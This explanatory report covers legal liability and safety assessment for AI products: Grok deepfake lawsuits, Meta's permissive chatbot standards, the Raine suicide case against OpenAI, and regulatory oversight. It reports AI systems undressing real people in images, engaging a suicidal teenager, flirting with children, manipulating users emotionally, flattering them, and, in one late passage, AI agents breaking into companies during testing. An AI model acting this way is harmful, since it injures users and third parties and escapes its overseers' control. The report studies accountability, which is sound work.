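American victims have turned to product liability because courts usually direct deepfake claims at individual users, while a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms. Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York in January 2026. MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) lists defective design and negligence among her claims. A proposed class action in California alleges that xAI failed to use standard safety measures, according to the ABA Journal. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a judge there has declined to pause the case or move it to Texas.

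In many American states, a plaintiff claiming defective design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In New York, as Baldocchi explains, the plaintiff must prove that the design was not reasonably safe and was a substantial factor in the injury. The jury then weighs the product's usefulness against its danger. Reuters' comparison would help a plaintiff show that a safer design existed. But xAI could answer that its rivals' tools are less useful, and the plaintiff would have trouble proving otherwise without results showing how the tools handle harmless requests.

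Few courts have applied these rules to AI. In one case, a mother sued over her child's death, which she blames on a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge let nearly all the claims proceed, according to a statement by her lawyer and the non-profit Center for Humane Technology. A ruling at that stage means only that the court will hear the claims.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and victims do not have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking foreseeable use into account. The developer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer that knows its filter misses some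 harmful outputs cannot use this defence, however hard the problem is to fix. But the directive compensates psychological harm only if it is a medically recognised condition, so many people humiliated by a fake picture would receive nothing.

Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, is suing xAI, now called SpaceXSI, in the High Court in London over sexualised images of her, including a video in which someone chloroforms her in preparation for a sexual assault. She wants the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" that stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. Blocking such images of one person is easier than recognising abuse in general, because a filter can look for one name and one face, although storing her face for this purpose raises privacy questions.

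Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) summarises SpaceXSI's written defence of 29 October. The company says that it removed the video and other images that broke its terms, and that reasonable people would recognise the rest as fictitious. It also argues that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". The company does not claim in any of these reported arguments that it was unable to block the images.

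## Whether the developer chose to allow the outputs

A company that could have blocked an output did not necessarily decide to allow it. Someone may have written a rule that permits it, but a manager may instead have dismissed a warning, or nobody may have thought to test the request.

An image looks the same whether or not the developer chose to allow it. When Grok put a stranger in a transparent bikini, the image didn't show what anyone at xAI had known or decided. A high success rate is only slightly more informative. Grok fulfilled 45 of the 55 requests in Reuters' first round, so users probably didn't have to trick it, but an untested tool could have complied as often.

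A chatbot's account of its failure is not evidence of the developer's intent. Around New Year, Grok's account apologised for a sexualised picture of two girls and called it "a failure in safeguards". Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) reports that xAI did not post the apology. A user had asked Grok for it, and another user could presumably have got a denial.

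### Four explanations and their legal counterparts

An investigator has to look at the company's records, its staff's accounts and its leaders' conduct to find out whether it chose to allow the outputs. This evidence can point to four explanations. The legal terms in the table vary somewhat between countries, and between criminal and civil cases.

| Explanation | What the people in charge knew and did | Nearest legal idea |
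|---|---|---|
| Policy | They knew the product would make such outputs and permitted it | Intent |
| Accepted risk | They knew it might make them and released it anyway | Recklessness, if taking the risk was unreasonable |
| Neglect | They did not know, but careful people would have found out | Negligence |
| Inability | They took reasonable care, and no workable safeguard existed | Usually no fault |

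A policy of allowing the outputs is clearly deliberate permissiveness. Accepting the risk also counts when the people in charge are practically certain that the outputs will follow, because releasing the product then amounts to allowing them. The law often treats that kind of certainty as intent, even if nobody wanted the result.

Accepting a known risk is not always wrong, since every developer that releases a model accepts some residual risk. A company that launches a photo editor expecting it to produce 100 abusive images in the first week has knowingly accepted that risk. Whether that is reckless depends on how bad the images are, what the product is good for, and how easily the company could have reduced the number. A company also accepts a risk if it finds that no filter works and launches anyway, because it could have left the feature out.

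Within a company, a moderator may know that a tool undresses women in photos while the executive who could switch it off does not. Lawyers can then argue about whose knowledge counts as the company's.

Most evidence about intent has an innocent explanation as well as a damning one:

| Evidence | Why it may suggest a choice | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written content rules | They permit the output | A drafter made a mistake that reviewers missed |
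| System instructions | They tell the model to comply or be provocative | The author had a different use in mind |
| Training and labelling guidance | Staff label explicit material for training | A filter has to learn from examples of what it should block |
| Internal warnings | Managers knew about the danger | The warning was vague or went to the wrong team |
| Safety staffing | The company spent little on prevention | It was growing fast, or other teams did the work |
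| Marketing | The company promoted the product as risqué | It was advertising lawful adult content |
| Product metrics | The company valued use above everything else | Nearly every consumer business measures use |
| Conduct after the harm was known | The company left the feature running | Engineers needed time to build and test a fix |

Warnings and later conduct are usually the best evidence for telling choice from neglect, because they show what people did once they had information about the harm. Staffing and metrics show a company's priorities, but a company with bad priorities may have failed to notice the harm.

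### Meta's written permission

Written rules can show much more directly whether a developer chose to allow an output. In August 2025, Horwitz, a reporter at Reuters, revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

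Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited content that sexualises children. He also acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent.

Stone's explanation is possible. People who approve a 200-page document may not read every example in it, so the permission may have come from a careless review. But a rule that treats children under 13 differently from older ones doesn't look like an oversight, because somebody had thought about the age cutoff. Contractors who followed the document would also have trained the chatbots to behave this way, regardless of Meta's other policies.

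The standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" outputs, according to the document. This is usual for a permissive policy, because companies have to define what they will tolerate even though few want their product to harm anyone. Meta could hardly blame users' tricks or technical limits for a conversation that its own standards allowed.

### The Raine lawsuit and OpenAI's changing rules

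A rule that a company has loosened is harder to draw conclusions from, since the company may have had good reasons. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT in which he discussed killing himself. His parents sued OpenAI in August. Ostrovsky (2025) reported that they amended their complaint in October, and that their lawyers said this changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

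The new theory, in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, is that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm in two steps:

- The guidelines of July 2022 listed self-harm as inappropriate content and called for a refusal such as "I can't answer that".
- On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with its first Model Spec. On mental health, ChatGPT was to let users "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. It was not to "change or quit the conversation".
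- On 12 February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. ChatGPT still had to avoid encouraging or enabling self-harm.

The change may have been smaller than the family's lawyers claim. They describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the guideline they reproduce covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and a teenager who writes that life feels meaningless isn't asking for any of those. Elsewhere in the complaint, they say that the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, and that the problem came from a conflicting instruction to "assume best intentions".

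A plausible innocent reason for the change is that a flat refusal could make someone in crisis feel rejected. But the developer had options besides refusing to talk and never ending the conversation. In September 2025, for example, a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately saying that it is not human and directing the person to people who can help.

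Edelson PC also argues that OpenAI could have intervened. The company's moderation system allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. If these figures are right, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it was unable to act on the clearest messages. The lawyers add that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted material outright. That comparison is weaker, because cutting off a suicidal teenager might endanger him, a risk that doesn't arise when refusing to reproduce a song.

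Some of the lawyers' other allegations fit neglect better than intent. The lawyers say that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests for GPT-4o into a week to launch a day before a Google event. They also infer from a later OpenAI document that the company had tested GPT-4o's safety with single questions. On one test of self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% with single questions but only 73.5% in conversations of several turns. If OpenAI had never run the test with several turns, it may not have known how badly its safeguards held up. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations. If it learned this before Adam's death, accepted risk is a better explanation than neglect.

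OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing in a November 2025 court filing that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reports that OpenAI also blamed "misuse", citing its terms, which bar teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar anyone from using it for self-harm. The company also invoked Section 230. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. These defences mostly concern what caused the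 death and who is responsible for it, which are separate questions from why OpenAI rewrote its rules.

No trial is in sight. In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) joined the Raines' case with 11 others and paused them all until a judge could take over the group. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen cases by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August.

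The other plaintiffs' claims also mix different states of mind. According to Reason (2026), four of the cases base negligence claims on an alleged breach of California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states also filed suits. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states cite the flattery and imitation of human emotion in some of OpenAI's models as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI can still contest these allegations, as it can the Raines' claims.

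### The Washington Post's investigation of xAI

Nobody has published an xAI rule that allowed Grok to undress strangers. The fullest account of what the company knew appeared in the Washington Post in February 2026. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, drew on internal documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymous. Their main findings rest on evidence of very different strength:

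| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| In spring 2025, xAI asked staff who shaped Grok's answers to sign a waiver accepting work with sexual and disturbing content | A copy of the waiver; two former employees also confirmed receiving it |
| xAI instructed its AI companions to use emotion, and in one case sexual talk, to hold users' attention | Source code from Grok's website |
| xAI at first told several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to make it, but had changed this by summer 2025 | Three unnamed people for the old rule, two for the change |
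| Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities | Two unnamed people |
| xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025 | Two unnamed people |
| Musk championed a measure of conversation time called "user active seconds" | Two unnamed people |
| Grok fulfilled about 90% of requests to undress someone | One unnamed worker's estimate |

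The documents are about explicit content and keeping users engaged. They are good evidence that xAI chose to offer a sexual product, but the evidence that it knew Grok was undressing real people comes mostly from unnamed sources. One exception is a public post on X from June 2025 about such requests, which had more than 27 million views. xAI also owned X, so it could easily have seen the post, but that doesn't prove that the people responsible for Grok did.

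The waiver has an ordinary explanation, because people who train a filter to recognise abuse have to look at abusive material. xAI's workers did some of this work. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* reports that they were told to isolate sexual images and stories involving minors to keep them from influencing later training. The changed labelling rule is harder to explain this way. xAI had kept sexual material out of the process to avoid teaching Grok to make it, so reversing the rule suggests that the company now accepted or wanted that result. But the worker who described the new rule said it allowed staff to label AI-made nude images of people, which could mean invented people.

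The 90% estimate comes from someone who worked with the image generator and often saw requests to undress people from spring 2025 onwards. It is that person's impression, not a count, and workers may have seen an unusual selection of requests, but it is close to the 82% that Reuters measured in January 2026. If it is roughly right, Grok's safeguards against such requests were already weak months before the edit button and Musk's bikini picture, and somebody at xAI could see that they were.

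It is less clear whether warnings reached anyone with authority. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams struggled to work out whom to contact at xAI. A warning lost between the two companies would be evidence of neglect, whereas an executive who received one and did nothing would be evidence of accepted risk.

*Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, published by CNN a few weeks earlier, cites a source who said Musk had long been "unhappy about over-censoring" by Grok and had complained about restrictions on the image generator at a meeting shortly before the scandal. A second source said that staff had raised concerns about inappropriate content with him. Around the time of the meeting, three senior people who worked on safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. The first source's account doesn't settle whether Musk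 wanted fewer limits on pictures of real people, which would be strong evidence that xAI chose to allow the outputs, or was complaining about refusals of harmless requests, which would be weak evidence.

Musk's public marketing is similarly ambiguous. In August 2025 he wrote that a "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies such as VHS succeed, which is an argument for pornography in general. During the scandal he shared bikini pictures of himself and others and boasted that Grok was reaching first place in app stores. Average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. This shows that xAI gained from the attention, but not that it planned the scandal.

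In January, before the Post's report, Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" and blamed "adversarial hacking" for unexpected results. His denial doesn't address the alleged warnings. Neither he nor xAI answered the Post's detailed questions, and X did not respond to a separate request.

### The allegations in France and in later lawsuits

French prosecutors suspect that Musk not only allowed the outputs but wanted the outrage they caused, ahead of a stock market listing. In March 2026 the Paris prosecutor's office said the controversy "may have been deliberately generated in order to artificially boost the value" of X and xAI, as eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* reports. The prosecutors summoned him and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, for voluntary interviews in April. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk had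 welcomed news that American justice officials would not help the French.

*Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France* (Davies, 2026) reports that by May the case had become a criminal investigation of Musk and X that also covers child sexual abuse images and disinformation. The investigation does not establish guilt. To prove the suspicion about the share price, prosecutors would need evidence of a plan, such as messages sent before the surge, because the rise in downloads is equally consistent with luck.

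Vergnolle mentions a lawsuit accusing xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material. If proven, that might reflect a decision, but it could also reflect a failure to check data collected from the internet. Ashley St. Clair told the Post that Musk could stop the abuse single-handedly and had refused to, but her negligence claim against xAI does not require proof that anyone refused. She is also in a custody dispute with Musk, which is a reason to look for other evidence to support her account of his motives.

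### The case for openly permissive products

Offering adult content is not a failure in itself, and the argument for doing so openly is strong. In many countries, adults can lawfully write erotica, paint nudes and make crude jokes about politicians. A few companies supply most of the AI that people use, so if they all banned this material, they would be restricting what millions of people can make to suit their own taste. The bans would also affect people with no interest in pornography, such as a nurse with a question about sexual health or a novelist writing about an assault.

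Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that developers can certainly build a check for children in images. But such checks slow the system down, use more computing power and sometimes make it reject harmless requests.

Altman defended looser rules in an October 2025 post, which the Raines' lawyers reproduce. He wrote that OpenAI's mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many users who had no mental health problems. He announced plans to allow "erotica for verified adults", under a principle to "treat adult users like adults". A company that announces such a policy is also easier to hold to account than one whose product quietly produces what its rules forbid.

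Musk said that, with the adult setting on, Grok allows American users "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", similar to what an R-rated film can show. The restriction to imaginary people matters because an invented character can't lose a job or receive threats when a picture spreads. Respect for adults' choices counts against such a picture of a real woman who has not consented, because she is an adult and the user has ignored her choice.

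The other arguments for permissiveness are also weaker when the images show real people. Satire of a politician rarely requires an image of her undressed. A strict filter would refuse some harmless requests, but these come largely from people editing their own photographs or trying on clothes virtually, and a company can build separate tools for those uses.

xAI's own terms made this distinction. According to Gold, they prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". Evidence that xAI welcomed adult content is therefore not evidence that it had a policy of permitting fake nudes of strangers. But the company may not have considered a bikini picture pornographic, so the rule might not cover many of the images that caused the outcry.

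Meta wrote the distinction into the standards for its chatbots. The standards required chatbots to reject requests for nude pictures of the singer Taylor Swift. If a user asked for a picture of her topless but covering herself, the standards suggested responding with a picture of her "holding an enormous fish".

A permissive product needs better safeguards for real people than a strict one. If a tool never makes nude images, its filter only has to recognise nudity. If the tool is allowed to make nude images of fictional adults, the filter must also determine whether the person is real, which is harder. A company that allows these images while employing two or three people on AI safety makes a foreseeable misuse more likely, even if its rules prohibit it.

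### Weighing the evidence

Suppose an investigator asks whether the people who could have restricted Grok already knew, before 28 December 2025, that it readily undressed strangers. "Choice" means that they knew and let it continue, whether as a policy or an accepted risk. "Neglect" means that they did not know. A piece of evidence supports choice only if it is more likely under choice than under neglect, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much:

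likelihood ratio = P(evidence | choice) / P(evidence | neglect)

A ratio of 4 means that the evidence is four times as likely if there was a choice. A ratio of 1 means that it doesn't help to decide between the two. The investigator starts with the odds of choice before seeing the evidence and multiplies them by each ratio in turn. The percentages here are invented:

| Evidence | Chance under choice | Chance under neglect | Likelihood ratio |
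|---|---|---|---|
| A waiver for staff who handle explicit material | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| Former staff report that they warned management | 64% | 16% | 4 |
| A safety team of two or three people | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 17 days between learning of the abuse and announcing a block | 50% | 25% | 2 |

If the investigator starts with odds of 1 to 3, which is a 25% chance of choice, the calculation is:

1/3 × 1.2 × 4 × 1 × 2 = 3.2

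Odds of 3.2 to 1 are a probability of 3.2 / 4.2, or about 76%. The small safety team doesn't change this estimate, because a company that neglects safety would have a small team too. The team's size is still a good reason to criticise xAI, and it may be the most quoted detail in the Post's report.

The ratio for the warnings allows for doubt about the sources. Suppose that warnings would have reached management 90% of the time under choice and 10% under neglect. Proof of the warnings would then have a ratio of 9. But the investigator has only a newspaper's account of what unnamed people said. Suppose such an account would appear 70% of the time if the warnings were real and 10% of the time if they were not:

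P(report | choice) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64

P(report | neglect) = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16

The ratio falls from 9 to 4. Copies of the warnings, with dates and recipients, would return it to 9 and raise the final probability from 76% to about 88%.

Multiplying the ratios is only valid if each piece of evidence adds something the others don't. Dodds, in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, and Knobloch, in *Media report*, both retell the Post's investigation, so each should have a ratio of 1. An investigator who counted them as two more reports of warnings would multiply by 4 three times instead of once and, without learning anything new, end up 98% sure that the developer chose to allow the outputs.

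Retellings can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Dodds changed the Post's "AI safety team" to xAI's "entire safety team". Vergnolle attributes the team's size to internal documents, but the Post attributes it to two unnamed people.

CNN did its own reporting, so its account of staff concerns deserves some weight. But its unnamed sources could be the same people who spoke to the Post. If the investigator gives the account a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, the probability rises from 76% to 81%.

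The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. With the four original ratios, someone who began with a 10% chance that the developer chose to allow the outputs would end at about 52%, and someone who began at 50% would end at 91%. Reasonable people can therefore read the same reports and disagree about whether xAI's leaders knew. They should still be able to agree on which missing document would do most to settle the question. Here it is probably the messages in which X's safety teams reportedly warned management.

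The companies say they learned of the abuse on 28 December, so they cannot claim they were unaware of it after that date. Even if they needed 17 days to build a filter, they could have turned off the @Grok account's image editing in the meantime. They left it on for everyone until 8 January, and for paying users after that, so at a minimum they accepted the risk that the abuse would continue.

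## Who should carry out and check the assessment

The companies' own files contain the messages that would show whether anyone warned xAI's leaders, along with most of the other records that a risk assessment depends on, such as test results, logs of refused requests and the reasons for a release decision. Some people conclude that only the developer can do the assessment properly, while others think the developer is the least suitable party to have the final say.

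### Leaving it to the developer

A developer can begin testing while a model is still in training, examine every version and search its own logs for misuse. OpenAI's forecasts from 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations relied on records that outsiders don't have. A developer can also act quickly. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o about two days after recognising the problem, while Ofcom has investigated X for almost eleven months without reaching even a provisional decision. And companies change their products so often that no outside body could review every change.

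A developer earns money from a release and loses money through delay, which may explain some recent changes to company policies. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as they approach dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a durable alternative. A weaker pledge doesn't prove that a company's tests are poor, and Anthropic has given a serious argument for its change, but each company could make the change by itself.

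A company can reduce the conflict of interest by giving its assessors power over the people who want to launch. The institute's recommendations suggest that even the leading laboratories have not fully done this. It recommends that OpenAI stop its leadership from being able to override the internal Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

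### What an outside evaluator needs

Outside evaluators do not profit from the release, and they often know more than the developer about a particular danger, such as pathogens or image abuse. However, they usually see only what the developer shows them. A favourable report from someone who spent three days with a filtered chatbot can give the public more confidence than is justified.

According to the late-2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk, unless a model has already proved comparably safe or the developer cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Signatories must give the evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. They also may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which matters because a developer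 that has seen the questions could train its model to pass them.

The access outside testers need depends on the risk. To test for weapons knowledge, they need the version with the fewest safeguards, just as the developer's own testers do. For a photo editor, they also need the finished product with every filter switched on. Testing the image model alone would predictably show that it can undress people in photos, but not whether the @Grok account would refuse such requests.

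The time evaluators have before release determines how rare a failure they can detect and whether the developer can still fix it. If the developer allows them 500 requests a day and they find no failures in five working days, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the harm rate at 3/2,500, or 0.12%. After 20 days without a failure, the bound is 0.03%. A low daily request limit can therefore weaken a test as much as a short deadline.

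Evaluators also need the freedom to publish. If the developer can block a report, readers who find no criticism cannot tell whether the evaluators found no problems or the company suppressed their findings. The developer has a fair reason to review a draft, because it might contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack. Setting a deadline for that review and giving evaluators the right to disclose that the company removed something would solve most of the problem.

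An evaluator that hopes for another contract from a developer has a reason to be lenient, but if nobody pays evaluators, only governments and well-funded charities can afford to do the work. One solution is for developers to pay into a common fund and for somebody else to choose the evaluator. The EU's AI Act already lets the AI Office appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

### How the leading developers compare

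The most detailed comparison of these conditions is in the same late-2025 edition of the index. It draws on company documents and the companies' survey answers.

| Developer and model | Deepest access for evaluators | Longest continuous access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | No safety training or filters | Two to three weeks | After company review, or freely for separate tests of the released model |
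| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filters off | Three to five weeks | Google wrote the reports internally |
| xAI, Grok 4 | No safety training or filters | More than five weeks | After company review |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Versions from before release | Not stated | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No safety training or filters | Not stated | Freely after release |

The institute found no mention of external testing for Meta's, DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models. Google DeepMind paid its evaluators for their time, but the entries for the other companies do not mention payment.

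xAI appears to have given evaluators better access and more time than any of its rivals did, yet a few months later Grok was publicly generating images that undressed strangers. The information about access and time calls for caution because it comes from xAI's own survey answer, which did not name the evaluators. It also concerns Grok 4, a language model, while a separate image model made the pictures. Generous access does not help evaluators prevent a harm if nobody asks them to examine the feature that causes it.

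OpenAI was more open about who did the work. It named nine groups, including METR and the British and American government institutes, and METR published its full report. But the external tests finished only after OpenAI had deployed GPT-5 widely among its own staff. The longest period of access it gave testers was also shorter than the 20 working days that the Code's drafters consider appropriate for most risks.

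For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies, using evidence collected up to 3 June. On risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first in this category because of its broader evaluations and varied external testing.

xAI fell from fourth to seventh place overall. The index reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and no procedure linking a breached risk threshold to a decision about deployment. xAI was also not among the five companies that returned the latest survey, so part of its low grade may reflect silence rather than bad practice. The grades are averages of expert opinion, and each expert could weight the evidence differently. They can separate a C+ from an F, but small differences between companies mean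 little.

### What the companies' frameworks commit them to

Outsiders can check a company's assessment more easily when the company has promised something specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the published safety frameworks of twelve companies for such promises. The researchers, from SaferAI, based 65 weighted criteria on risk-management practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored every company on every criterion, giving their reasoning and any supporting quotations for each score.

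Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score that any company achieved on each criterion:

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

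A company that copied all its rivals' best commitments would score three times the median, which makes it hard to argue that stronger commitments are impractical. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries without waiting for new science. Yet the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

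Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. Outsiders cannot show that a company broke a promise to consider something. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better for helping companies improve than for helping others hold them to account.

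The scores measure written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its document. The benchmark is demanding and comes from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of this study's researchers. People who doubt that AI companies should resemble nuclear operators will give the low totals less weight. Several companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have since revised their frameworks.

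### What regulators can demand

Regulators can compel a company to produce evidence that it would not give an evaluator. They can ask for the records behind a decision as well as access to the model, and fine a company that does not comply.

Regulators can also punish a poor assessment, and they can identify some failings without running any tests. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, gives two examples under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million after finding that its risk assessment relied on general information about e-commerce and did not examine Temu's own service. In preliminary findings, the Commission called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered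 outside evidence about how many of them use Facebook and Instagram.

The public may learn little from the process, however. When someone asked Ofcom whether X had submitted its risk assessment, the regulator replied that it held the information but that the law prohibited it from answering (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). British law requires platforms to complete an assessment but not to send it to Ofcom unless Ofcom formally requests it, so an assessment can go unread until something goes wrong.

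Regulators also lack staff. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) writes that the unit supervising the riskiest general-purpose models is small, and that even fewer independent experts are available to evaluate them. He cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the AI Office should have at least 160 people for this work by 2030. Regulators are also vulnerable to political pressure. Vergnolle writes that the American government is pressing European regulators to scale back their enforcement of the Digital Services Act.

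### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Does it require an assessment? | Must the developer publish it? | Does it require an outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Yes | The full report goes to the AI Office | Under the Code, yes, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, following the developer's own framework | A summary, along with the framework | No |
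| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, following the developer's own framework | Information about its safety protocols | No |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | No known duty | Yes, by auditors the company hires |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request documents and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Access can include source code, according to Christoph. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum would be more than €9 billion.

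In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice", so it does not plan to start with fines. These discussions could fix problems faster than a legal case, but outsiders will find it hard to judge what a developer conceded in private. The AI Act does allow the Commission to make a developer's commitments legally binding.

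The break-ins by AI agents at Hugging Face and three other companies may provide the first real test of these powers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover testing before release because of an exemption for research. If they are right, the Commission's powers would not apply at the stage when the OpenAI model did its damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open this month.

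California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to use any. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law therefore gives developers some reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

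New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, goes further than either state on outside checks. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have chosen their auditors. If the companies also pay these auditors and control what they publish, the audits will have the same weaknesses as today's external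 tests.

The two state laws deal with catastrophic risks, so neither would have required xAI to assess the danger that Grok would undress strangers in images. The laws relevant to that danger are mostly those on platforms, privacy and intimate images.

### Where the Grok investigations stand

Neither the European Commission nor Ofcom had published a finding on Grok by early December 2026. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its network. It is also checking whether X carried out a separate assessment of Grok's functions and sent it to the Commission before deploying them. This second question should be easier to settle, because it depends on whether the assessment exists and when X sent it. The Commission's €120 million fine against X dates from late 2025 and concerns separate, earlier breaches, for which the Commission accepted X's proposed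 remedies in July, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

Ofcom narrowed its investigation into X on 14 October. The regulator is still gathering evidence and examining whether it has reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), although The News International called the change a new phase. If Ofcom finds such grounds, the next step is a provisional notice. It planned another update before the end of the year.

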